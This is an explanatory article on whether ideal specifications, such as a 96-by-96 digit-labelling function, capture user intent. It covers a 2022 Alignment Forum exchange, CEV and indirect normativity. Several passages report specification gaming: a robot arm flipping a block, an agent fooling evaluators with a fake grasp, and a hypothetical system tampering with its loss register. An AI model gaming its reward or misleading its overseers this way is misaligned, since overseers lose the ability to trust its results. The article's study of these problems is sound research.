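# Ideal specifications that capture user intent without an implementation

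## Digit recognition as the example, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, an ideal specification is a statement of the output a user wants from a system for every possible input, whether or not anyone can compute those outputs. The idea matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, because developers use examples to train many modern systems for jobs that nobody knows how to program directly. Researchers disagree about whether an ideal specification captures what a person wants, and about how much of that is preserved when developers replace the specification with a finite set of examples and a numerical score.

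The usual example is reading handwritten digits. The inputs are all greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 shades. The target function, which maps every possible input to the output the user wants, labels each image with a digit from 0 to 9 if it plainly shows that digit, and with X if it is ambiguous or shows no digit. Someone who needs to read numbers off paper forms with a camera of that resolution could reasonably point to this function as what they want, even though nobody knows how to write it as a program.

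### The size of the table

An image of this kind has 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels of 8 bits each, or 73,728 bits in total. So there are $2^{73{,}728}$ possible images, or about $10^{22{,}194}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no machine will ever store the function as a list.

Still, the number of possible images is finite, and any function with finitely many inputs is computable in principle. A program could simply list each image with its label. Michael Nielsen makes the same point about circuits in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A NAND gate is a component that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and enough NAND gates wired together can carry out any computation. Some circuit with 73,728 input wires therefore gives the right label for every image. The digit function is unlike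 the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case.

The practical obstacle is that nobody can fill in the table or write a short rule to replace it. A person labelling one image a second would take about 17 hours to label 60,000, a negligible fraction of the table. A short rule might start by describing a 9 as a loop with a straight stroke running down from its right-hand side, but Nielsen warns that anyone who tries to make this precise gets lost in "a morass of exceptions and caveats and special cases". Some people leave the loop open, and some slant or curl the stroke. A reasonably compact procedure presumably exists, since people read digits with brains of finite size, but they do this almost entirely unconsciously and so cannot write the procedure down.

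If you pick the shade of every pixel at random, you get something like television static, so almost every row of the table has the label X. A program that always answers X would agree with the target function on all but a tiny fraction of images, yet it could not read a single digit. Counting the rows a program gets right is therefore useless for judging how close it comes to what the user wants. The program should instead be judged on the images that turn up in use, that is, on a particular *distribution* of inputs.

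MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. They are smaller, at 28 by 28 pixels, and each is labeled with a digit, never X. There are still about $10^{1{,}888}$ possible images of that size, so the training set specifies 60,000 rows of a much smaller table and leaves the rest unspecified.

### Specifications and programs

Software engineers were debating the distinction between a specification and an implementation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A specification states what the output must be like. An implementation produces the output, and can be a program or, in this case, a trained network. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, uses sorting as one example. The output must contain exactly the items of the input, and they must be in order. Similarly, the greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number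 that divides both, which for 12 and 18 is 6. Neither specification includes a method for finding the answer.

Fuchs was replying to two computer scientists, Hayes and Jones, who held that a specification should state properties and leave out algorithmic detail, partly because programmers tend to copy whatever structure they find in it. Fuchs answered that a machine can often run such a specification almost as it stands, by generating candidates and testing each one. For example, it can sort a list by trying arrangements until one is in order. This is very slow, since ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements, but it works without anyone having to invent a sorting method.

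The same trick fails for digits, even though there are only eleven labels to try, because the specification provides no test that a machine can run. "In order" has a definition that a machine can apply, but "plainly shows a 7" depends on a human reader's judgment. The digit function is easy to state only because the statement relies on an ability its readers already have.

A developer therefore has to give the machine something else. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels. The *ideal specification* is the hypothetical description that fully matches what the designer wants. The *design specification* is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, and the *revealed specification* is how the finished system behaves. In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification might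 be a formula that penalises the robot for being slow or coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is whatever the robot then does. For digits, the ideal specification is the table of $10^{22{,}194}$ rows, and the design specification is a set of labelled images and a scoring rule. In image classification, as Rudner and Toner put it, "misclassify as few of the training images as possible" stands in for "classify any image correctly".

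### One image of a 7

Suppose a developer has a labelled sample, which is a finite set of images, each paired with a label meant to agree with the target function. One image is a scan of a 7, with the label 7.

The computer receives the scan as a list of 9,216 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A neural network processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer outputs eleven numbers, one per label, scaled to add up to 1 so that they can serve as probabilities. The weights start out random, so early answers are poor. For example, the network might give "1" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other nine labels.

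Next comes the loss function, a rule that scores the network's output, lower being better. A common choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single image looks only at the probability $p$ that the network gave to the correct label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p.$$

The loss is 1.61 with $p = 0.2$. It would be 0.11 with $p = 0.9$, and zero with complete confidence in the right answer.

Training then asks, of every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The collected answers are the *gradient*, and calculus supplies them all in one pass. Gradient descent moves each weight $w$ a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

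$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. For cross-entropy the first link in this calculation is pleasantly simple. The gradient at each of the eleven final scores (the raw numbers before scaling) is the probability the network gave minus the probability it should have given. That makes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "7" and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for "1". The step therefore pushes the score for "7" up and the score for "1" down, and the weights in earlier layers shift so as to help. Shown the same scan again, the network might now put 0.23 on "7", for a loss of 1.47. Then the developer's program moves on to another image, or more often a small random batch of them, and repeats this many thousands of times.

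All this depends on small changes in the weights having small effects. Nielsen illustrates this with perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neuron that outputs either 0 or 1. A small change to a weight can flip a perceptron's output, so a correction that turns a mistaken "8" into a "9" can also scramble the network's answers on all the other images. Replacing the abrupt step between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve removes the problem.

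The label 7 was the only part of this calculation that came from the target function. Gradient descent had no access to the labels of images outside the sample, and many settings of the weights would give the right answer on every image in the sample but disagree on other images.

*Generalisation* is how a trained network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. For digits it tends to go well. The 74-line program in Nielsen's chapter reads them with over 96 percent accuracy, and later chapters of the book raise that above 99. But such figures normally describe new images that are much like the training images. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector whose developers train and evaluate it on cows in grassy fields. It may come to rely on the grass, score well, and then miss a cow standing on sand.

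### How much of the function a user can supply

Digit recognition is a fairly favorable case. People who want something from a machine are often in a better or far worse position, so an argument that works for digits may not apply to other tasks.

For some problems, such as finding greatest common divisors or playing tic-tac-toe, the user can write the program directly. Nielsen's introduction, *What this book is about*, opens by describing conventional programming as breaking a big problem into many small, precisely defined tasks. A user who can do this has the whole target function in usable form and doesn't need training data.

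With digits, the user can only label examples. But any literate person can look up a row of the table on demand, in about a second, without knowing how they do it.

For other tasks, the user cannot produce the right output but can check a proposed one. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it exceptional because, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the system is judged by exactly what the user wanted. Checking can also be subjective. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. The judges did not need to know how the robot's joints should move. However, a video can look right without being right, whereas a sound proof checker accepts only correct proofs.

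A check can replace even a program the user could have written. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* points out that one could list every possible strategy for tic-tac-toe, play them all against each other and keep the one that wins most often. This requires a template for legal play and a way to score games, but no knowledge of how to win.

The user who can only describe how an answer *would* be reached is in the worst position. "Do what I would approve of if I had years to study the matter" describes a procedure, and perhaps picks out a definite function, but nobody can carry out the procedure even once. "Whatever a careful reader would call this image" also describes a procedure, but the user can ask a careful reader. Some researchers still want functions of the first kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of work at the Alignment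 Research Center (ARC), lists among the ingredients of ARC's plan "a mathematically well-defined function (even a slow and impractical one)" that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, for goodness. It mentions several candidates, including deferring to a model's guess about the user's idealised future self. The account calls this ingredient the most neglected part of the agenda.

### The exchange of 2022

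The 96 by 96 function comes from a comment thread on "Will Capabilities Generalise More?", a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. The post collected arguments for and against a claim by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky that once an AI system's abilities start to carry over to new domains, they will carry over further than its alignment does. One argument against the claim was that training on human preferences corrects a system's aims much as training on facts about the world corrects its beliefs. A commenter objected that the only thing correcting the system is the loss function, which doesn't capture what people really want.

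Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought this objection was confused and looked like a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another kind belongs. Turner asked for any concrete case in which a reward function (a score that training tries to raise) did "capture" what someone wanted. The first answer was tic-tac-toe, with a reward of +1 when X has won, −1 when O has won and 0 otherwise, assuming the user wants X to win in as few turns as possible. This is slightly off, since a quick win and a slow one both total +1 unless the training procedure discounts later rewards. Turner would accept the idea for an idealised game, but asked for a real-world example. The answer was the digit function, which its proposer admitted to having no idea how to implement.

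The two did not reach agreement in the thread, and a third view has since been proposed as an alternative. The first view is that the digit function captures what the user wants from a digit reader, and that labelled data and losses that agree with it also do so, though imperfectly. The second is that a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and need not reflect the user's goal, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. Turner (2022) later developed this view at length in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Four years after that, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed that people should express their intent through many partial requirements, each with its own loss, input distribution and pass mark, and then test whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others it has never encountered.

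## The view that an ideal function captures what the user wants

In the 2022 thread, the person who proposed the digit function said that it "captures what I really want" from a digit reader, at least in some settings, such as reading numbers off paper with a camera of that resolution. As a result, the proposer argued, labelled images that agree with the function, and the losses a developer derives from them, also capture what the proposer wants. They do so imperfectly, because training may not reach the best possible score (suboptimality) and the network may go wrong on images outside the sample (generalisation failure). The proposer did not regard the lack of a program as an objection.

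### From tic-tac-toe to digits

In the earlier tic-tac-toe example, the user can write down the whole reward. "X has won" has an exact meaning, so anyone can check how well the reward matches what the user wants. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about games in general in *Alignment of Language Agents*. A program can correctly compute who won at chess, but they warn that such a reward signal may not be available for more complex tasks.

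Turner wanted a real-world example, and the proposer's answer distinguished two things this might mean. One is that a real game exists physically, on a board or in a computer. The other is that people often have no compact statement of what they want. The digit function isolates the second, because a digit reader does little in the physical world beyond receiving an image and returning one of eleven labels.

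Turner conceded that anyone who had the function in this example could use it as a classifier and get the desired behaviour on every image, and that it would supply exact gradients towards the desired outputs. But Turner denied that this makes the function represent anybody's goals, since goals and losses are different types of thing.

The concession suggests a workable meaning for "captures". A function captures what a user wants in a given use if a machine that computed exactly that function would leave the user with nothing more to ask for. Different uses can call for different functions. A clerk typing up paper forms wants a doubtful scan labeled X so that somebody checks it. An archivist might prefer a best guess, and so want different labels on the same images. Neither set of labels would help a forensic examiner who needs to know who wrote the numeral.

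### What has to be true

It is easy to show that the target function, $f^*$, exists. Any assignment of labels to the $2^{73{,}728}$ possible images is a function, and one of those assignments matches careful readers on every image they agree about. The argument is weaker for the images they disagree about.

It is harder to make sure that the function somebody specifies is the one they mean. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over, which raises that face more easily than stacking does. A fuller formula would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but conditions like these are easy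 to forget. The digit function avoids this kind of mistake because it is defined by a reader's judgment instead of a formula, so it cannot leave out a feature of 7s that the reader notices but can't describe.

Even if $f^*$ captures what the user wants, a training set does so only if its labels agree with $f^*$. A literate person can label digits correctly, apart from occasional slips, but in other tasks this agreement is not guaranteed. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent learning to grasp objects from human feedback learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. A digit classifier cannot corrupt its labels in a comparable way, because it cannot change the scan.

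Finally, the loss must score agreement with the labels, and here the mathematics is on the proposer's side. Suppose the sample contains images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the network gives label $y$ the probability $q(y \mid x)$ on image $x$. The average cross-entropy is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q\big(f^*(x_i) \mid x_i\big).$$

No term can be negative, and $L$ is zero only if the network puts all its probability on the correct label for every image in the sample. A small loss also limits how many images the network can get wrong. If its top answer on an image is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most ½, so the loss on that image is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An average loss of 0.05 therefore means the network is wrong on at most 7.2 percent of the sample.

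### The two admitted leaks

Both of the proposer's reservations show up if we split the error rate that the user eventually experiences:

$$\text{error in use} = \text{error on the sample} + (\text{error in use} - \text{error on the sample}).$$

The error on the sample reflects suboptimality, and the difference in brackets reflects generalisation. For example, a network might misclassify 600 of its 60,000 training images (1 percent) and 3 percent of the images it receives in use. Of those 3 percentage points, one comes from imperfect training and two come from failure to generalise to new images.

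Suboptimality is the more benign problem, and it has a different effect here than it does with a faulty reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to the intention. Weak training protects the designer in that case, but a loss built from $f^*$ gives no such reason to prefer it, because no function can achieve a lower loss than $f^*$. Other functions can achieve the same loss, though, by giving the right label on every training image and different labels elsewhere. Turner's worry about safety concerns some of these functions.

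The user can at least measure the generalisation leak, because someone who can label the training images can also label new ones. If 10,000 new images are drawn at random from the same stream that the reader will process in use, then by Hoeffding's inequality there is less than a one in a thousand chance that the measured error rate is off by more than two percentage points. This guarantee no longer applies if the stream changes, for instance because the office buys a different scanner.

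Inheritance can also fail for a whole part of the table. MNIST has no images labeled X, so a network trained only on MNIST, with ten possible outputs, cannot return X for a coffee stain, however well it reads digits. Its training data match the target function on every row they contain, but they include no rows showing what the clerk wanted for unreadable scans.

### Specification without implementation in formal methods

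Formal methods, which are techniques for stating mathematically what software should do and proving that it does so, offer the best precedent for treating a specification as complete without an implementation. Fuchs's two conditions for sorting, that the output has the same items as the input and that they are in order, are easier to write than a fast sorting program. Merge sort, for example, cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. A programmer has to get the indices right, decide when to stop cutting, and handle empty lists and lists of odd length. The specification includes none of these details and leaves the choice of sorting algorithm open. A customer who agreed to the two conditions and then received a buggy program would complain about the program, because the conditions would still express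 what the customer wanted.

The same example shows how a precise statement can miss what the customer wants. If the customer had asked only for the output to be in order, a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would meet the request.

The halting problem shows that a function can be specified in one sentence even though no program can compute it. Let $H(p)$ be "yes" if the program $p$ eventually stops when it receives its own text as input, and "no" if it runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so $H$ has a definite value for every program. Suppose that some program computed $H$. A programmer could use it to build another program, $q$, which takes a program's text, computes $H$ for it, runs forever if the result is "yes" and stops if the result is "no". Given its own text, $q$ would stop exactly when $H(q)$ is "no", which is exactly when $q$ runs forever on that input.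 This is a contradiction, so no program computes $H$.

Someone could even collect labelled data for $H$ by running a million short programs for a minute each, labelling the ones that stop "yes" and any that provably repeat the same step forever "no". These labels would all agree with $H$, even though no machine can compute it. The digit function, by contrast, has a finite table, so some program certainly computes it. If having no implementation does not make $H$ a defective specification, having no *known* implementation can hardly make the digit function one.

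Some AI safety proposals depend on separating the specification from the implementation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which of those effects people would accept, and need not describe how to act well. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

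This precedent supports the claim about capture much better than the claim about inheritance. A proof that a sorting program is correct starts from the specification and covers every possible list, whereas training starts from a sample because a specification like "plainly shows a 7" is not in a form a verifier could use.

### Why a specification need not be short

A user's wish can be definite even if it is too long for anyone to write down. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. In the example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so you identify her from a photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which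 meets the condition you set but does not save her.

If you then forbid explosions, your mother might fall out of a second-story window and break her neck. Each patch rules out one disaster but leaves others possible. You also care whether she is burned or traumatised, and somewhat about the family dog. The wish eventually becomes "a giant lookup table" of your judgments on every possible future. This resembles the digit table, with futures in place of images.

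Yudkowsky measures the length of such a wish by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a typical assignment of eleven labels to all 96 by 96 images, no program is much shorter than the table itself, which takes about 3.5 bits for each of its $10^{22{,}194}$ rows. The digit function must have a far shorter description, since human brains can apply it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human values. Some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

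So a specification's length is no reason to deny that it captures what someone wants. But the essay does make it harder to be sure, outside narrow tasks, that anyone has specified the right thing. You could judge any particular rescue once it was described to you, just as you can label any particular image. But you cannot predict which of your values a rescue will affect, so you do not know which examples to provide. The user of a digit reader hardly has this problem, because the reader has so few options. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish made to a machine that can do nearly anything must include an entire human morality to be safe.

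Some readers have taken the essay to predict that machines would find human values hard to understand, a reading Yudkowsky rejected in a note of May 2024. The point was how complex values are, and therefore how much has to go into an AI system's goals. A system could predict your verdict on every rescue and still not use those verdicts as its goal. Similarly, a network that reads digits well could contain an accurate model of what people call a 7 without its output following that model.

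### The gap between what designers intend and what they build

Rudner and Toner explain a distinction between ideal and design specifications that Ortega and Maini (2018) drew earlier, in a survey of AI safety that uses examples from video games and gridworlds (simple simulated worlds made of squares). The capture claim is about the ideal specification, while the inheritance claim is about how much of it carries over into the design specification.

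Kenton and colleagues use the gap between the ideal and design specifications to define *misspecification*, which they treat as a mistake by the designer in implementing the task. This definition assumes something close to the first view, because an implementation can fall short of the designer's intention only if that intention has some definite content. They also describe a research strategy based on the first view, which is to specify an objective that captures what people want and then optimise for it. Their main reservation is that designers are still likely to get the objective wrong, so that the system does whatever the faulty objective rewards.

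On a broad definition, the specification includes not only labels and losses but also the environment in which a system learns and the algorithm that trains it. The user's intent can therefore be lost in several places, most of which the digit example avoids.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of text from the web, so its "correct" label is whatever word somebody wrote. Web text contains biases and factual errors, and filters remove only some of them. If a user wants true answers, many of these labels disagree with the target function. The inheritance claim assumes that labels agree with the ideal, as a careful reader's labels for digits do, so it applies only weakly to next-word prediction.

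The training algorithm can also change the result when everything else stays fixed. Suppose people sometimes interrupt a robot while it learns, and its designer wants it to behave as though interruptions never happened. Kenton and colleagues cite a proof by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) that the Q-learning algorithm converges to behaviour that ignores the interruptions, while a similar algorithm, SARSA, does not. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best available action next. SARSA uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. A designer could therefore get the reward right and still pick the wrong algorithm. The claim in the 2022 thread mentioned only data and losses, so it needs the further condition that the training method does not spoil what the data and losses preserve.

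A designer may also fail to specify what should happen in situations unlike the training data. With digits, this omission is only in the design. The ideal function still has an entry for every image, since a person can look at an odd scan and decide how to label it. For open-ended tasks, the ideal may have gaps as well. Kenton and colleagues mention a tester who asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" and got nonsense in return. A designer who had never thought about nonsense questions would have had no particular answer in mind to compare with the model's.

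The LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* adds that even with a perfect score function, people would still have to implement it on correct assumptions about the environment and make sure the agent did not tamper with it. The digit example set aside these real-world problems.

### Goals defined by a process that nobody runs

In the cases so far, the user could always supply an answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes what happens when the user cannot. Early AI had to get computers to do things that people can do but cannot describe precisely, such as identifying dog breeds, but people do not even agree that they know how to act ethically. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* also starts from the problem that no satisfactory definition of human values exists.

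*Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an attempt to state the ideal by describing how to arrive at an AI system's values instead of listing them. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry explains it as specifying those values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a description exact. He defined the AI system's goal as whatever an emulation of a human would eventually decide on if it had access to powerful resources in a hypothetical environment and could deliberate for as long as it liked. The emulation is a simulation detailed enough to think as the person would. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but claimed that it might be the first precise specification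 of a goal that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The definition picks out a particular result even if nobody runs the process. For comparison, nobody has ever counted the primes below $10^{100}$, but their number is a particular integer, and mathematicians can estimate it at about $4.36 \times 10^{97}$ using the prime number theorem and its refinements. Similarly, an AI system with Christiano's goal would only need to reason about where centuries of someone's thinking would probably lead, not simulate it. Defenders of the approach add that people can already make some sensible guesses about this, so a system as capable as people should be able to as well.

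However, the comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Mathematicians can prove how far off their estimate of the primes might be. Nobody has a similar bound for predictions of what a person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years. It is hard even to say what would make such a prediction good enough, whereas a digit classifier can be judged by its error rate on new images.

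Other critics doubted that the definition captures the right thing. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised only the *outsourcing* of the problem, since he left the details of how to extrapolate values entirely to the emulated people. It recommends working out the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealising it by its own criteria, and giving the result to the AI system. The natural reply is that delegation was the purpose, since it lets people under time pressure leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

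The weakness of Christiano's definition seems to be that its deliberator is unavailable, not that it delegates the hard work. "Whatever a careful reader would call this image" also delegates the hard work, yet it is a perfectly good definition of the digit function, and careful readers are available. If Christiano's deliberator were too foolish for the task, or went mad after a century alone with a computer, the definition would still specify an exact goal, but it would be the wrong one, and nobody would have seen any output that might have revealed the error.

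Another objection was that if the emulated person reasons about the AI system that will adopt their conclusions, the system might be able to steer them towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Defenders suggested a process that takes no input from the system. This prevents direct influence, but the emulated person could still choose to imagine what the system would do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

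Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had earlier proposed an ideal for humanity as a whole, starting from an example with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that one. A friend who knows where the diamond is would not feel helpful handing over A, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's *volition*.

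Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to everyone and to much larger changes. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. CEV counts these wishes where people agree. Yudkowsky names three ways the extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, where a person might turn out to want any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. Fred would accept the diamond case at once. He would need long education and argument to accept a result at medium distance, and one at long distance would be incomprehensible to him.

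Yudkowsky also separates specification from implementation, comparing a description of the goal to explaining toast, and building a system that pursues it to explaining a toaster oven. But the specification in the 2004 essay is itself unfinished. The procedure that would take a reading of Fred's brain and return his volition appears only as "something complicated". Christiano presents his definition as precise, though it may not capture what people want. CEV is closer to what people might mean by their deeper wishes, but it is unclear whether it defines a single function.

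Yudkowsky's text contains reasons for that doubt. Versions of Fred who learned for years under slightly different conditions would probably design different AI systems. CEV was also meant to be only an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that could determine which procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that one. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different final ones. Critics go further, arguing that tiny differences along the way could change where the process ends. CEV's design partly accounts for this. The system acts only on wishes that cohere, and if the process becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

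*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises a more basic objection. It argues that we have no theory of what in a person can become wise, which CEV needs but does not supply. We therefore cannot tell whether a given model of the person, or a given environment, would preserve that part of them. A simulation of someone might think faster and know more without becoming wiser.

The strongest use of the idea is in moral theory. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* suggests that the question of what is right, if it means anything, is about the result of running a certain logical function, which extends our present way of deciding by adding knowledge, arguments and self-understanding. On that theory, people refer to an ideal function nobody has computed whenever they talk about ethics. This would make it legitimate to reason about such functions, but their values would be no easier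 to find.

### What a definition achieves without labels

A definition like this is exact, so it gives people far more to criticise than "Do what is good" would. The objections to Christiano's proposal were possible only because it specified a person, an environment and a rule for using the result.

An ideal function also settles some cases, since people can be confident about a few of its outputs without running anything. For example, Yudkowsky's Fred has never heard of a solar system or a paperclip, but he would not want anyone to build an AI system that fills the solar system with paperclips.

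An ideal definition of what the user wants also gives a sufficiently capable system something to reason towards, but only if the system already has that definition as its goal. The definition does not explain how to give the system that goal. Gradient descent needs labels or scores, and a phrase such as "the values this person would reach" supplies neither. In his later statement of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced system on complicated targets. The definition helps them with the remaining problem of choosing a target, but no one else can use it yet.

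The inheritance claim, that a sample preserves the intent of an ideal function, gives little support here because no one can draw a representative sample from CEV. A developer could still collect a few examples of slight extrapolation. Someone could open box B in front of Fred and ask him again, or let people read the evidence on a question for a month and record how their answers change. These would be genuine labels, but only for a slightly extrapolated Fred, because a real person can't become much better informed than that and then report their answer. If a network learned from these labels and then produced a verdict for a far more extrapolated Fred, present-day Fred could not tell whether it was correct.

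## The view that a loss function shapes a network and represents no goal

Alex Turner accepted nearly every factual claim the proposer made about the digit function but objected to the phrase "captures what I really want". In the thread under *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, Turner complained that the phrase hides several separate facts about how training works and encourages people to look for the wrong thing when they design a loss.

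### What Turner granted and denied

Turner conceded that the digit function would classify every image correctly and supply exact gradients, but added two warnings. The first was that not all interpolating models, which get every training image right, are safe. The second was that a system that planned how to keep the number in the computer's loss register low over time would kill everyone and tamper with the register, though Turner thought it unrealistic to assume that training would produce such a system. Both warnings are about the danger of minimising a loss, so someone could accept them and still think that the digit function states what a clerk wants.

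Turner denied that the loss function represents the user's desires. Turner also held that it cannot be aligned or unaligned with those desires, except to the extent that its updates tend to push a network towards its intended use.

The proposer thought both denials were wrong. The exception in the second is also rather wide. If labels that agree with the digit function push networks towards reading digits, a developer has a good reason to prefer those labels, and this is much of what the proposer meant by saying that labels inherit the user's intent.

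### The type objection

Programmers describe a function by its *type signature*, which states what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out. For the digit function $f^*$ and a loss $\ell$, the signatures are

$$f^*: \text{images} \to \{0, \dots, 9, X\}, \qquad \ell: \text{probabilities} \times \text{labels} \to [0, \infty).$$

The digit function turns an image into a label, and the loss turns a network's probabilities and the correct label into a number that training uses to compute changes to the weights. A desire is about how the world, or the system, should be. The clerk, for example, wants the numbers in the database to match the numbers on the forms. Neither function's signature contains any reference to databases, forms or one thing being better than another.

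The proposer asked what the type signature of a desire for good classification is. Presumably Turner wanted more than a goodness score for each pair of image and label. Turner did not know what the type signature was, but was sure that it was not that of a loss function. Turner guessed that some of a person's values might favour plans in which the AI system classifies images in certain ways.

That is less evasive than it sounds. You don't need a theory of hunger to know that hunger isn't a number. But a difference in type settles less than Turner suggests. A floor plan isn't a desire either, and it can still record exactly which house somebody wants. Given the digit function and a distribution of images, we can also construct something much more like a desire, namely a ranking of classifiers. Classifier $g$ is at least as good as classifier $h$ when

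$$\Pr[g(x) = f^*(x)] \ \geq\ \Pr[h(x) = f^*(x)].$$

This ranking is about how the system should behave, and $f^*$ does most of the work in defining it.

The objection is partly right, because the digit function specifies what the clerk would like best but not which failures the clerk would rather put up with, and real networks always have some failures. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 1 percent of scans. One returns X whenever it fails, so the clerk looks at the form. The other returns a wrong digit, so a payment of £100 goes out as £700. The clerk strongly prefers the first, but they rank equally. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between these failures either. If the correct label is "1", a network that puts 0.2 on "1" and 0.8 on X has a loss of 1.61, and so does a network that puts 0.2 on "1" and 0.8 on "7".

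Turner's main point in the thread was the broader one that loss and reward update whatever a network is computing and don't also have to indicate what anybody wants. Another participant objected that finding a loss function that captures what we want is the alignment problem, and that the rest is easy. Someone else replied that the rest is hard too, because you would still have to build a system that pursues that loss and not some intermediate target. Turner rejects their shared assumption that the finished system ought to pursue its loss at all.

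### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner blames part of the confusion on the word itself. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* includes a list of four things that people mean by it:

- the physical loss, which is the computation that actually runs on a machine during training
- the mathematical loss, an idealised function that people can prove theorems about, such as cross-entropy over the labelled images of MNIST
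- a loss that "represents" a goal, or is "aligned with" it
- the loss that an agent supposedly wants to keep low.

Turner would keep the physical and mathematical senses of "loss" and stop talking about losses that represent goals. When people say an agent wants low loss, Turner would ask which loss they mean. The agent might want a particular memory register to hold a small number, or it might want its predictions to match the labels that arrive later. Only the first kind of agent has a reason to break into the register.

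Turner distrusts talk of loss functions representing goals because it is ambiguous. The claim that a loss function is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, for example, could mean that a system can record a low loss in memory only by actually writing a good novel. It could also mean that, in an idealised problem, only text of the kind found in good novels minimises the loss. Or it could mean that training a network with this loss, in some particular set-up, will produce a language model that writes good novels when asked. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

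The digit claim holds up fairly well under Turner's questions, which make it more precise without showing it to be empty. The claim that a machine can get a low number into memory only by reading digits is false, because a faulty chip could put one there. But the idealised claim is provable, since the cross-entropy over all possible images is zero only for a network that gives every image its correct label with certainty. The claim about training is empirical, and Nielsen's short program is decent evidence for it. The proposer seems to have meant the idealised claim, plus a hedged version of the one about training. Turner's questions weaken the claim about novels more, because nobody has the idealised function for novels.

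### The chisel and the statue

Turner's essay mainly argues against a plan to write an objective that captures what you want very closely, train an AI system on it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Alignment researchers call the problem of finding the right objective *outer alignment*, and the problem of getting the system to adopt it *inner alignment*. Turner thinks that each may be harder to solve than the whole problem of making AI safe, and that neither has to be solved.

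The argument compares a loss function to a sculptor's chisel. The loss function carves patterns of computation into a network and can then be discarded. It doesn't have to resemble the network it shaped, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

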